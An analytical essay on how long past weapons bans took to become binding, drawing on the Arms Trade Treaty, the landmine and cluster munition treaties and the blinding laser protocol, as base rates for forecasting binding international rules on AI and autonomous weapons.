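# How Long Weapons Treaties Take, from First Campaign to Binding Rule, and What That Tells Forecasters About AI

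## What is being measured: campaigns, treaties and base rates

States have made treaties against particular weapons since at least 1868, when a group of mostly European governments gave up exploding bullets. Later treaties cover poison gas, biological weapons, anti-personnel landmines, cluster munitions, lasers built to blind people and some nuclear tests. Forecasters often use this record to estimate when the world might adopt binding rules on artificial intelligence (AI), because governments feared those weapons but also wanted to keep them, and many now feel the same way about AI. A binding rule is an international agreement that creates legal duties for the states that join it, so declarations and voluntary commitments don't count.

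If weapons treaties are the guide, then, how long until a binding international rule on AI?

For nuclear testing, the time from first call to binding rule depends on which ban counts as the rule, and on whether counting stops when diplomats finish the text or when it becomes law. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to tests in 1954. Nine years later the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed a partial ban, which still allowed underground tests. Diplomats finished a ban on all tests in 1996, 42 years after Nehru's call. According to IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026), a short history from a doctors' movement against nuclear weapons, that treaty has still not entered into force, 72 years after the call. These choices settle much of a forecaster's answer, even if the forecaster doesn't notice making them.

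### How states make a treaty

A weapons treaty usually goes through eight steps: proposal, campaign, negotiating mandate, talks, adoption, signature, ratification and entry into force. The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013, which regulates international sales of conventional weapons such as tanks and rifles, went through all eight.

Governments, campaigners, scientists and lawyers all propose treaties, and many proposals make no progress for a long time. For *Evolution of Treaties*, Bennett (2025) interviewed 21 diplomats, officials and researchers and compared ten arms control treaties. The study found that technical work, such as drafting definitions and working out how inspectors might detect violations, often starts decades before any formal negotiation. This work then goes unused until the politics change. Bennett traces the first suggestions of an arms trade treaty to the mid-to-late 1990s.

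The next stage is a campaign, an organised and sustained push for the rule. Sympathetic governments do much of the campaigning, alongside campaign groups and the International Committee of the Red Cross, the Geneva humanitarian body that promotes the laws of war. For the arms trade treaty, Amnesty International, Oxfam and a network of groups concerned with small arms launched the Control Arms campaign in 2003. Britain, Japan, Mexico and Australia led the effort among governments.

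It is hard to say how much campaigners matter. Bennett concluded that campaign groups had started the process only once, for landmines, and that elsewhere they mostly brought forward a treaty that some government already partly wanted. Interviewees put campaigners' early influence on the full nuclear test ban at zero. Most interviewees had worked for governments or the UN, so they may well underrate campaigners. Still, the finding is a good reason to count a sustained diplomatic push as a campaign even without a pressure group behind it.

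A negotiating mandate is the decision by states to open formal talks, with a stated subject, a venue and usually a deadline. Campaigns often stall before they get one. In 2006 the UN General Assembly passed a resolution that only began exploring an arms trade treaty, and negotiations did not start until 2012. Efforts to agree a treaty on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, have stalled at the same stage. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), a conference in Geneva in November 2026 could not agree to negotiate one. It gave a group of government experts two years to draft an "instrument", and the states put off deciding whether it will be binding.

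Government delegations conduct the talks. Bennett's interviewees said that most of the bargaining happens in small groups, often picked by the chair, and that a partisan or incompetent chair can make progress impossible. Larger and richer delegations get heard more. Some small countries send diplomats instructed only to take notes.

Adoption is when the negotiating states settle the final text, which does not yet bind any of them. States then sign. Under the definitions in the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*, a state that signs subject to ratification is obliged only to refrain, in good faith, from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. Ratification is the state's formal consent to the treaty's obligations. The time between signing and ratifying lets a government win approval at home and pass any laws it needs.

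Entry into force is the date a treaty becomes law for its members, and its drafters choose the condition that triggers it. The Arms Trade Treaty needed 50 ratifications and entered into force in December 2014, twenty months after adoption. The full test ban instead requires ratification by particular states. The Brussels Times's *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026) reported that several of them have held out.

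### Consensus and voting

A forum's rules determine how easily one government can stop this process. In a consensus forum, any state can block a decision. An ordinary treaty conference adopts a treaty by a two-thirds vote by default, unless two-thirds of the states present choose a different rule. The General Assembly can also adopt a treaty by vote.

The conference negotiating the Arms Trade Treaty worked by consensus, and in March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the text. Within a week, its supporters took the same text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by a large majority on 2 April.

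The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is the consensus forum that comes up most often in the history of weapons bans. States adopted it in 1980 and it entered into force in 1983. It consists of a framework agreement, which contains almost no restrictions, and five protocols that contain the rest. The protocols cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war. States join each protocol separately, so membership varies. *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, a guide from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), counted 126 parties to the convention in July 2023 but only 97 to the protocol on leftover explosives. Any party can propose a new protocol at any time. The parties meet every year and hold a larger review conference every fifth year, and expert groups work between meetings.

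The CCW's founding text never uses the word "consensus". Tim Caughley of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research reviewed the rules on the blog Disarmament Insight (2011). Article 8 says that states shall adopt new protocols in the same manner as the convention, which they adopted by consensus, and the rules of procedure refer back to Article 8. Some governments in 1980 had opposed a strict consensus rule and accepted consensus only because they had few objections to the text. Caughley therefore argued that the parties could vote on lesser matters, such as which of two drafts to work from.

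In practice, the CCW has operated by consensus. In 2021, Russia and Cuba stopped it from holding even informal consultations on its incendiary weapons protocol, according to Human Rights Watch's *Countering Consensus through Humanitarian Disarmament* (2021). The recent mandate for its experts on autonomous weapons required them to work and adopt their report by consensus (United Nations, 2025).

Outsiders have a modest role in the CCW. The United Nations' *Draft Rules of Procedure of the Third Review Conference* (2006) let the Red Cross observe the deliberations so that governments can draw on its expertise. Campaign groups may attend public meetings, submit papers at their own cost, and speak if the chair invites them and the meeting approves, but working groups normally meet in private.

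Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, wants states to move the subject from the CCW to a stand-alone process or one under the General Assembly. The General Assembly is attractive because the subject has had more support there. On 29 October 2026, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on AI weapons (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Three weeks later the CCW's 128 parties could not agree on a treaty mandate, with the United States and Russia among the opponents.

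Caughley argues that consensus, properly used, pushes everyone towards a compromise that the widest possible group can accept. This is an advantage when the weapon belongs mainly to a few powerful states, because a General Assembly vote cannot oblige an unwilling power to join a treaty. Bennett's interviewees thought General Assembly resolutions could persuade undecided governments but not the big ones. A campaign that leaves a consensus forum will probably get its text sooner, but without some of the states it most wanted.

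### Where the clock starts and stops

Timing a treaty requires choosing a starting point. The first-proposal clock starts at the earliest known proposal for the rule. The campaign clock starts with the first organised campaign or sustained diplomatic push. The negotiation clock starts with the first formal proposal or the opening of formal talks and ends at signature, which usually comes soon after adoption.

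There is the same choice at the other end. The clock can stop at adoption or at entry into force. Or it can wait for the leading-power test, which asks whether the two leading military powers of the day accepted the rule. For the Arms Trade Treaty the dates come out like this:

| Clock starts at | Date | Time to adoption (April 2013) | Time to entry into force (December 2014) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First known suggestion | mid-to-late 1990s | 14 to 18 years | 16 to 20 years |
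| Organised campaign | October 2003 | 9½ years | 11 years |
| First formal proposal | December 2006 | just over 6 years | 8 years |
| Opening of formal talks | July 2012 | 9 months | 2½ years |

The treaty fails the leading-power test because the United States signed but never ratified it, and Russia never signed. China, which was arguably already the second power by 2013, joined in 2020, but without the United States the treaty fails whichever country counts as second.

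So the same treaty took nine months or twenty years, depending on the measure. Unless labeled otherwise, durations in this report run from the start of the campaign to the treaty's adoption.

The first proposal is a poor default starting point because nobody can date it reliably. Bennett's own database dates the first suggestion of the partial test ban to 1963, the year of the treaty, which makes a nine-year effort look as if it took a few months. It is also odd to start counting from an idea that one diplomat raised and everyone then forgot for a decade.

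Counting from the opening of formal talks has the opposite problem. States tend to open talks when they already expect a result, so this measure omits the years of persuasion beforehand and every campaign that never won a negotiating mandate. Bennett found that shorter negotiations were more likely to succeed, partly because there was less time for governments, staff and security conditions to change. That finding is useful to a diplomat planning a conference but doesn't help much with AI, because most proposals for global AI rules are still at the campaign stage.

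Adoption is the better default stopping point because it usually has a single clear date. The wait for entry into force depends heavily on the threshold the drafters chose, so it partly reflects their ambition. But using adoption means counting treaties that a weapon's main owners ignore. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), from the Washington think tank CNAS, cites the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof's point that a ban is hard to call a success if nearly every state ratifies it except those that make or use the weapon. Each duration should therefore be listed with a separate yes or no for the leading-power test.

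### Base rates and reference classes

Suppose a couple want to know how long their new kitchen will take. The builder says six weeks, but half of the twenty kitchens already redone on their street took more than eleven. The eleven weeks is a base rate, a measure of how often or how fast something has happened in a set of past cases. That set, here the twenty kitchens, is called the reference class.

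Forecasters start with how long other kitchen renovations on the street took, and then consider the builder's estimate, which comes from a plan. Plans rarely include late deliveries or rotten floorboards. Nobody could have predicted which of these would affect a given house, but the times for past renovations already include such delays. The couple can start from eleven weeks and adjust for what is special about their own kitchen, and anyone who disagrees can see how much they adjusted and why.

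Timetables for treaties can be too optimistic. Løvold reported that in October 2026 Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, proposed that CCW states negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons, with fifteen days of talks in each of the next two years and a draft ready by 2028. The timetable was sensible, but within a month the conference had declined to commit to a treaty.

The choice of reference class matters as much as the arithmetic. The couple could count only old houses, which are more like theirs, but that would leave them with six cases instead of twenty. They also have to decide whether to count the neighbours who gave up halfway and still have no working kitchen. If they leave those out, they will underestimate how long the work takes.

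Studies of treaties often leave out failed attempts. Bennett identified 35 arms control treaties and chose ten to study closely, using criteria that included how many states had ratified them and how well members complied. That is a reasonable way to learn how successful treaties come about, but it cannot show how often attempts succeed. According to CNAS, arms control among states is the exception, and most of the time they compete in military technology with no agreement restraining them.

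Statisticians use survival curves to count campaigns that have not yet won a rule alongside those that have, because the time an unfinished campaign has already lasted is also informative. For example, the CCW has discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years, so if that campaign ever produces a treaty, it will have taken more than ten years.

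## When the clock starts: landmines and cluster munitions

Governments adopted treaties banning anti-personnel landmines and cluster munitions about five years after campaign groups formed an international coalition against each weapon. People who think the world can ban a weapon quickly usually cite these two cases. But the Red Cross had worked on mines since the 1950s, and several governments proposed a ban on cluster weapons in 1974. Measured from those earlier efforts, the landmine treaty took about 40 years and the cluster munitions treaty almost 34.

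### Landmines before the campaign

An anti-personnel mine explodes when a person steps on it, touches it or comes close. Armies laid mines widely in the Second World War, yet the only rule on mines in the Geneva Conventions of 1949 forbade armies to force prisoners of war to clear them, according to *Convention on the Prohibition of the Use, Stockpiling, Production and Transfer* (Casey-Maslen, 2010).

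The Red Cross then drafted wider rules to protect civilians from new weapons and methods of war in general. A Red Cross conference discussed the text in New Delhi, and the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library reproduces it as *Draft Rules for the Limitation of the Dangers* (1957). On mines, the draft would have required only that armies chart the minefields they laid and hand over the charts after the fighting. Even so, governments hardly responded, and the Red Cross could take the draft no further, according to an introduction on lagen.nu, a Swedish legal site. Many of its provisions resemble ones that states accepted twenty years later, in the 1977 Additional Protocols to the Geneva Conventions.

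In the 1970s the Red Cross tried again, with three expert meetings in Geneva, Lucerne and Lugano between 1973 and 1976. At the Lucerne meeting, in the autumn of 1974, government experts discussed particular conventional weapons and identified landmines as one that needed its own rules. Some governments hoped to write such rules into the 1977 Protocols but could not agree on them, so the UN called a separate conference, which adopted the CCW in October 1980. Maresca and Maslen, in *The Banning of Anti-Personnel Landmines*, describe the Red Cross meetings as the basis of that convention. Its second protocol restricted how armies could use mines and booby traps but did not stop anyone from making or selling them.

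For the next ten years governments did little more about mines. Pressure came instead from aid organisations, which kept encountering mines in their work. Williams (1999), in *The International Campaign to Ban Landmines*, recalls that refugee agencies, medical charities and development groups all had to rearrange their programmes around the problem. Jody Williams, who coordinated the campaign and shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize with it, dates the organised effort to late 1991 and early 1992, when a handful of these groups began to work together.

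Six organizations formally launched the campaign in October 1992. The Nobel Prize website's history, *International Campaign to Ban Landmines*, lists them as Handicap International, Human Rights Watch, Medico International, the Mines Advisory Group, Physicians for Human Rights and the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation. They wanted a ban on using, making, stockpiling and transferring anti-personnel mines, and more money for mine clearance and victims. The campaign had no central office, and in its early years members kept in touch mostly by fax and telephone.

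Few specialists expected a ban on landmines. The Red Cross (ICRC) reported that several participants at one expert meeting thought a ban unrealistic. Manufacturers had made five to ten million mines a year for 25 years, and the participants doubted that governments would accept a ban their armed forces opposed.

### Why the campaign left the CCW

At first, the campaign and its allies worked through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). In 1993 France called for a conference to review the convention, and that December the UN General Assembly called for a halt to mine exports. Belgium passed the first national law against anti-personnel mines in March 1995. The Red Cross began a public campaign the same year, its largest yet, and media companies donated advertising space.

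The review conference met in Vienna in September 1995 and failed to agree. It ended in Geneva on 3 May 1996 with a stricter version of the mines protocol, well short of a ban. By then, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Ottawa Treaty*, about 40 governments wanted a ban and 57 wanted only limits.

On those numbers, the supporters of a ban would have lost even a majority vote. Maslen and Herby (1998), who were both in the Red Cross delegation at the talks that later produced the treaty, blame the consensus rule for this result in *An international ban on anti-personnel mines*. The rule did give every mine-using state a veto, but the supporters' bigger problem was which states were taking part, and they could only solve it by meeting somewhere else.

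On the day the conference closed, Canada announced that it would host a meeting of governments that favoured a ban. Fifty states, including the United States, took part in Ottawa from 3 to 5 October 1996, and another 24, including Russia, sent observers. In his closing speech the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited every government to return before the end of 1997 to sign a finished treaty. He had not warned the other delegations, and Williams writes that even the governments most committed to a ban were horrified.

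### How the Ottawa Process worked

Axworthy had set a deadline before there was a mandate or an agreed text. The meetings over the next fourteen months became known as the Ottawa Process, and they differed from ordinary arms talks in three ways.

One government, Austria, wrote the text. Its diplomats brought a draft to Ottawa but did not hand it out there, then circulated it worldwide in November 1996. A core group of ten supportive states, including Mexico, the Philippines, Norway and South Africa, steered the effort. Austria revised the draft after an expert meeting in Vienna in February 1997, which 111 governments attended, and again after one in Bonn that April.

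Governments also chose whether to join as voting participants. In Brussels in June, 97 of the 156 governments present signed a declaration in favour of a total ban. Only governments that supported the declaration could vote at the final conference, and the rest attended as observers. A government therefore had to endorse the treaty's purpose before it could vote to weaken it.

The final conference's rules, which Norway modelled on those of the 1977 Protocols, also let delegates settle any point by a two-thirds vote if they could not reach consensus.

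The supporters also avoided the subject most likely to slow them down, which was inspections. At Bonn, some governments wanted detailed inspections like those in disarmament treaties, while others thought a clear prohibition mattered more. The Red Cross sided with the latter and reminded delegates that states had largely respected older weapons bans that had no inspection system. The final treaty requires annual reports and allows fact-finding missions, but creates no inspectorate.

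The conference opened in Oslo on 1 September 1997. The United States asked for an exception for its forces in Korea, another for anti-personnel mines packaged with other munitions, and a transition period. Another government wanted permission to use mines temporarily in "exceptional circumstances". The other delegations rejected all of these requests. Williams says the treaty came out stronger than the draft under negotiation. That is fair on exceptions, but delegates gave states four years to destroy their stocks, while an earlier Austrian draft had allowed three.

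Negotiators adopted the text on 18 September, within the three weeks allowed. Representatives of 122 governments signed it in Ottawa on 3 and 4 December. The treaty needed 40 ratifications and then a six-month wait, and it entered into force on 1 March 1999.

### Cluster munitions and the Oslo Process

A cluster munition is a bomb, rocket or shell that opens in the air and scatters smaller bomblets, sometimes hundreds of them, over a wide area. Some bomblets fail to explode and lie in the ground much as mines do. American forces had dropped enormous numbers of cluster munitions on Laos and Vietnam. At Lucerne in 1974, Sweden and several other governments proposed outlawing those designed to spray people with fragments. The military powers did not want to give them up, and the CCW of 1980 contained no rule on them.

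The subject came up again after NATO's 1999 bombing campaign over Kosovo, when Human Rights Watch called for a moratorium. In November 2003, campaign groups meeting in The Hague formed the Cluster Munition Coalition. It first asked governments to stop using, making and trading the weapons until they had solved the humanitarian problems, and only later called for a treaty ban.

Israel's war with Hezbollah in the summer of 2006 left southern Lebanon littered with unexploded bomblets. That November the CCW's members again failed to agree to negotiate a cluster munitions treaty, and Norway announced that it would host talks elsewhere. In Oslo in February 2007, 46 of the 49 governments present promised to conclude a treaty by the end of 2008. Delegates refined the text at conferences in Lima, Vienna and Wellington and adopted the treaty in Dublin on 30 May 2008. Governments signed it that December,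 and it entered into force on 1 August 2010.

The cluster munitions treaty followed the Ottawa method used for landmines. Casey-Maslen points out that in both cases a single state launched the process, a core group supported it, and a diplomatic conference outside the United Nations adopted the treaty. Many of the cluster treaty's provisions also follow the mine treaty's.

The Dublin negotiators did make more concessions. The treaty exempts weapons that carry fewer than ten bomblets, provided each bomblet is heavy, can find its own target and can disable itself. It also lets members fight alongside allies that still use cluster munitions, which mattered to governments that expected to fight on the same side as the United States.

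### Five years or forty

| Clock starts at | Date | Time to adoption | Time to entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Landmines** | | | |
| Red Cross draft rules | 1957 | almost 40 years | 41 years |
| Lucerne expert meeting | September 1974 | 23 years | 24½ years |
| Campaign launched | October 1992 | just under 5 years | 6 years 5 months |
| Canada's challenge | October 1996 | 11½ months | 2 years 5 months |
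| **Cluster munitions** | | | |
| Lucerne proposals | autumn 1974 | almost 34 years | almost 36 years |
| Coalition formed | November 2003 | 4½ years | 6 years 8 months |
| Oslo Process launched | February 2007 | 15 months | 3 years 5 months |

The argument for starting the clock when the coalitions formed is that nobody was pressing governments for a ban before then. There is good evidence for this in the case of landmines. Governments ignored the 1957 draft, and nobody seriously tried to go further in the decade after 1980. Williams adds that the end of the Cold War made governments freer to act, because the two superpowers no longer dominated diplomacy. If she is right, much of the time counted from 1974 was spent waiting for the Cold War to end.

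There was organised pressure earlier, though. Three expert meetings in four years, followed by a UN conference, were a sustained diplomatic push, and a push by governments counts as a campaign here. The late start for landmines is still justified because the diplomats of the 1970s wanted restrictions on how armies used mines, which they got in 1980, about six years after Lucerne. The ban was a new demand, so it should be timed separately.

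The same defence fails for cluster munitions, because the governments that spoke up in 1974 did want a prohibition and failed to get one. A forecaster can reasonably treat their effort and the later coalition's as separate campaigns, since different people ran them a quarter of a century apart. The list of cases then needs two entries, a failure in the 1970s and a success that took four and a half years.

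The argument for starting the clock early is that the coalitions finished a job others had begun, using texts, experts and evidence built up over decades, and that the five years cover only the last stage.

The texts partly support this. The mine treaty's definition of a mine is the CCW's with a few words added, and its definition of "transfer" is almost a copy. The ban on using mines to harm civilians indiscriminately rests on principles that states had long accepted. Austria would have needed more than a few weeks to write a draft from scratch.

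Much of that material was recent, however. Maslen and Herby trace the Austrian draft to the CCW review of 1995 and 1996 and to disarmament law, especially the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1992. The review took place during the campaign, so the five-year figure already includes it. If we started the clock at any earlier treaty the draft borrowed from, there would be no obvious place to stop. The limits on unnecessary suffering in the mine treaty's preamble go back to the 1868 ban on exploding bullets, but it would make no sense to say that the landmine campaign lasted 129 years.

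The campaign's best evidence came from its own members, who had seen what mines did in countries such as Cambodia. Mines have killed or injured 65,000 people there since 1979, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia. The experts at Lucerne could not have known about these casualties. Expertise is a better example of what the campaign inherited, because the Red Cross kept lawyers working on the problem even in quiet years.

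The cluster munitions campaign inherited far more, mostly from the landmine campaign. It had a treaty to copy, a negotiating method that diplomats had already tried, and some of the same organisations. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions* (2026) notes that the group was a founding member of the cluster coalition, and it had also helped to found the landmine campaign. The second ban was quick partly because the first had worked, so the two bans are weaker evidence that treaties take five years than bans from two unrelated campaigns would be.

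Measured from the start of the campaign, the landmine treaty took just under five years and the cluster munitions treaty took four and a half. Both figures are approximate because they depend on which event counts as the start. Counting from the first organised meetings in late 1991 adds almost a year for landmines. Counting from the 1999 call for a moratorium adds four years for cluster munitions, although an appeal by one organisation is barely a campaign.

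The figures of 11½ and 15 months are misleading because they leave out the years of persuasion that came first. Axworthy could not have made his offer in 1992, before that persuasion had taken place.

### The states that stayed out

Both treaties fail the leading-power test. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan have joined neither. Landmine Monitor (2025), the campaign's annual survey, counted 166 countries in the mine treaty before the recent departures and 31 that had never joined.

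In 1998, Maslen and Herby argued that this was not fatal, because no major treaty on the laws of war had won universal support at the outset and some states took decades to ratify the 1925 ban on using poison gas. For a time, the behaviour of states outside the mine treaty supported them. Casey-Maslen judged in 2010 that China, Russia and the United States were in practice respecting many of its provisions. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that the United States used banned mines only once after the treaty, in Afghanistan in 2002, and produced no new ones.

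That restraint has weakened. Russia has used anti-personnel mines extensively in Ukraine. In late 2024 the Biden administration agreed to send American mines to Ukraine, and on 2 December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth lifted the geographic limits on their use by American forces. Restraint on cluster munitions has weakened too. Humanity & Inclusion (formerly Handicap International) says Russia has used them repeatedly in Ukraine, and it cites reports of Ukrainian use and American transfers from July 2023. Russia, Ukraine and the United States have not joined the cluster munitions treaty.

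### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

Russia's neighbours concluded that they could no longer safely follow a rule that Russia did not. Lithuania acted first. In July 2024 its parliament voted 103 to 1, with four abstentions, to leave the cluster munitions treaty, according to Defence Blog's *Lithuania exits cluster munitions convention amid geopolitical tensions*. The defence minister, Laurynas Kasčiūnas, said that such conventions matter when all countries adhere to them, and Russia did not. The ICRC objected that no state had ever before withdrawn from a global humanitarian treaty.

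In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving the mine treaty as well. They said in a joint statement that their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice" to defend NATO's eastern flank (JURIST, *Poland, Baltic states recommend withdrawing from Ottawa Convention over security concerns*, 2025). Finland's prime minister took the same position in April. HillNotes' *Executive Summary* (2026), from Canada's Library of Parliament, describes the departures that followed as the first in the treaty's history.

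| State | Treaty | Gave notice | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | Cluster munitions | September 2024 | 6 March 2025 |
| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | Landmines | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | Landmines | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | Landmines | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

Finland cited growing security threats as its reason for leaving, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ban lifted*. Sandboxx, a military news site, reports that Poland joined in 2012, had dismantled its whole stockpile by 2016, and then left because of the threat from Russia. Finland, Lithuania and Poland now plan to make new mines.

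Leaving was so quick because both treaties require only six months' notice. But if the departing state is at war when the six months run out, its withdrawal has no effect until the war ends. Mexico had proposed a rule of this kind during the Ottawa Process, when some governments worried that states would leave just when the ban mattered most. The rule keeps a state that is already at war in the treaty, but it also gives a state that fears an invasion a reason to leave before one starts.

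Ukraine could not withdraw from the mine treaty while at war, so it announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty. According to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), Ukraine's foreign ministry defends the suspension by arguing that Russia's mass use of mines gives the aggressor a one-sided advantage. At their annual meeting in December 2025, the other members replied that the treaty does not allow suspension. They also expressed "regret" over the five withdrawals, wording that New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, thought too weak.

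The mine treaty had 162 members in 2026. Five departures from 166 would leave 161, so at least one state has presumably joined. All five states that left border Russia. Norway, which hosted the conference that adopted the treaty in 1997, also borders Russia but has stayed in.

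## A ban made before the weapon spread: blinding lasers

On 13 October 1995, the Vienna conference that failed to agree on landmines that autumn did adopt one new rule, a ban on laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. Hardly any army had blinding lasers yet, whereas mines and cluster munitions had maimed civilians for decades before states banned them. Lawyers and campaigners call a rule made this early a preventive, or preemptive, ban. Opponents of autonomous weapons often cite the laser ban.

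### From science fiction to a draft

Armies have used lasers since the mid-1960s to measure the distance to a target, and later to guide bombs and missiles. A laser can destroy part of the retina in a fraction of a second, and binoculars worsen the injury by concentrating the beam. Sweden raised this danger at the Red Cross meetings in Lucerne and Lugano in the 1970s, but some participants thought such weapons unlikely, and few backed a ban. Arkin (1995), in *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*, dates Sweden's first proposal to 1973.

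The sustained effort began in October 1986, when Sweden and Switzerland took a draft resolution to an international Red Cross conference calling the use of laser weapons against people illegal. Louise Doswald-Beck, a Red Cross lawyer who worked on the issue throughout, writes in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1996) that a few states interested in the weapons objected and most of the others thought the subject was science fiction. The conference only asked governments to take care when developing new weapons. Sweden raised the issue in the UN General Assembly in 1986 and 1987 and met the same indifference.

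The Red Cross then searched the specialist military press, found that laser weapons were being developed, and held four expert meetings between June 1989 and April 1991. The experts studied how lasers damage the eye and how blindness compares with other war wounds. The comparison mattered because opponents of a ban argued that a soldier was better off blind than dead.

At the last meeting, 37 officials from 22 countries disagreed about whether the law already forbade blinding by laser. The laws of war prohibit weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, and lawyers judge what is unnecessary partly by how useful the weapon is. The US Army had concluded in 1988 that blinding an enemy soldier with a laser was lawful. Carnahan, a retired US Air Force lawyer, still defended that view after the ban in *Unnecessary Suffering, the Red Cross and Tactical Laser Weapons* (1996). But most officials at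 the meeting agreed that a new CCW protocol would be sensible, and governments could adopt one without settling whether existing law already forbade blinding by laser.

They also needed a conference where they could adopt it, and the CCW did not yet hold regular reviews. France requested a review conference in 1993 because of landmines, and Sweden had to press hard to keep the agenda open to other subjects. Sweden and the Red Cross submitted drafts in August 1994. By January 1995, 25 countries had spoken in favor of a protocol. Only the United States opposed having one at all, but under the consensus rule it could block the protocol alone.

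### The American reversal

By 1995 the United States had spent an estimated $400 million or more on laser weapons without fully fielding one, according to Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995). The most advanced was the Laser Countermeasure System, which soldiers would mount on an M16 rifle. The Army described it as a device for disabling enemy optical equipment, but it could burn a human retina from 3,000 feet.

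In May 1995 Human Rights Watch published details of ten American laser weapon programmes. That spring the Chinese company Norinco had shown a portable "laser disturber" at an arms fair, with a brochure promising to "injure or dizzy" enemy eyes. Doswald-Beck thought these weapons helped the campaign because officials could no longer treat the problem as distant.

Fifty-one members of Congress wrote to the defense secretary, William Perry, on 31 July, urging a ban. On 1 September, three weeks before the Vienna conference, Perry prohibited the use of lasers designed to cause permanent blindness and backed negotiations. The Army had signed a production contract for its rifle laser the day before. The Pentagon cancelled the programme on 5 October, while delegates in Vienna were finishing the text.

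Ann Peters, who attended the conference for Human Rights Watch, writes in *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1996) that the reversal happened because Perry found little support among senior officers for blinding as a way of fighting. Jan Lodal, a Pentagon official, said that many people were uncomfortable with it and that there were "no ascertainable military requirements" for it.

### What the protocol forbids

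Article 1 forbids states to use laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, even if blinding is only one of the weapon's combat functions. States also may not transfer such weapons to anyone. The ban covers blinding of "unenhanced vision", meaning the naked eye or an eye behind glasses or contact lenses. Article 2 requires states to take "all feasible precautions" against permanently blinding people with their other lasers, including by training their forces.

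The protocol defines permanent blindness as an irreversible and seriously disabling loss of sight. The threshold is vision worse than 20/200, meaning that a person cannot see at 20 feet what people with normal vision can see at 200 feet.

That leaves a good deal legal:

- **Rangefinders and target designators.** Armies may use them even if they sometimes blind someone by accident.
- **Dazzlers.** These lasers are meant to impair sight only temporarily. The Red Cross warned that no laser can be guaranteed only to dazzle, because one that dazzles at long range will blind at a shorter one.
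- **Lasers aimed at optical equipment.** The protocol exempts blinding that is an "incidental or collateral effect" of attacking such equipment.
- **Lasers that kill.** Just Security's *To Ban New Weapons or Regulate Their Use?* points out the oddity that a laser may lawfully incinerate a soldier but not be designed to blind one.
- **Research, production and stockpiling.** The protocol restricts only use and transfer.

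The exemption for optical equipment caused the most argument. A laser aimed at binoculars blinds the person holding them without damaging the binoculars. Doswald-Beck argued that such an injury was not incidental, so the exemption could not excuse it. In November 1995, a US Army lawyer read the protocol much more loosely, as a ban on mass blinding that left soldiers free to blind individuals. Perry rejected that reading the following May.

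### How the narrow text won consensus

Most of the gaps in the protocol exist because a government that could have blocked it asked for them. The Red Cross had proposed a ban on blinding as a method of warfare, whatever the weapon, but several countries would accept only a ban on blinding with lasers. Britain and the United States feared that a soldier who accidentally blinded someone with a rangefinder would face war crimes charges, so the negotiators made the duty in Article 2 apply to states instead of soldiers.

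Article 1 closely follows the wording of Perry's new policy, so the United States could hardly refuse it. Ten states wanted to ban production as well, but four states objected that this would require inspections, which there was no time to negotiate, and negotiators dropped the idea. The exemption for optical equipment was added during informal talks on one of the last evenings, apparently to satisfy delegations that still disliked Article 2.

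Supporters of a stricter ban also won some concessions. France had understood "specifically designed" to mean designed only to blind, which would have exempted any weapon with a second purpose. The Red Cross persuaded the Americans to spell out that the ban covered any weapon designed to blind, even if it had other functions. Austria got a ban on transfers included.

Governments adopted this text by consensus at the same conference that deadlocked over mines under the same rules. Agreement on mines was harder because armies everywhere already relied on them, while almost no army would have to give up a laser it was using. Consensus makes a treaty hard to reach mainly when some member badly wants to keep the weapon.

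The protocol entered into force on 30 July 1998, after 20 states ratified it. It passes the leading-power test because Russia spoke in favour of a ban in 1994, the United States came to support one in 1995, and both later ratified the protocol.

### Nine years, if the clock starts in 1986

| Clock starts at | Date | Time to adoption (October 1995) | Time to entry into force (July 1998) |
|---|---|---|---|
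| Lucerne meeting | September 1974 | 21 years | almost 24 years |
| Swedish and Swiss draft resolution | October 1986 | 9 years | almost 12 years |
| Formal drafts submitted | August 1994 | 14 months | just under 4 years |
| Negotiations open | January 1995 | 9 months | 3½ years |

The best start date for the campaign is 1986, because Sweden then had a partner and, soon afterwards, the Red Cross. But Mines Action Canada's *Lessons from Protocol IV on Blinding Laser Weapons* (2014) notes that Sweden also pursued the subject in the talks that produced the CCW, which could also support a start date in the 1970s. The public campaign began only in September 1994, when the Red Cross published a brochure for a wide audience, and succeeded thirteen months later.

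The argument that preventive bans can be won in about nine years has five premises:

1. Armies could build blinding lasers, and some wanted to.
2. States banned the weapons before they spread.
3. The ban took nine years from the start of sustained pressure.
4. The main military powers accepted the ban and have kept to it.
5. Other new weapons are similar enough for campaigns against them to go the same way.

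Armies could certainly build blinding lasers. It is less clear how much they wanted them, because after one summer of debate the Pentagon gave up a programme that had been in development for two decades.

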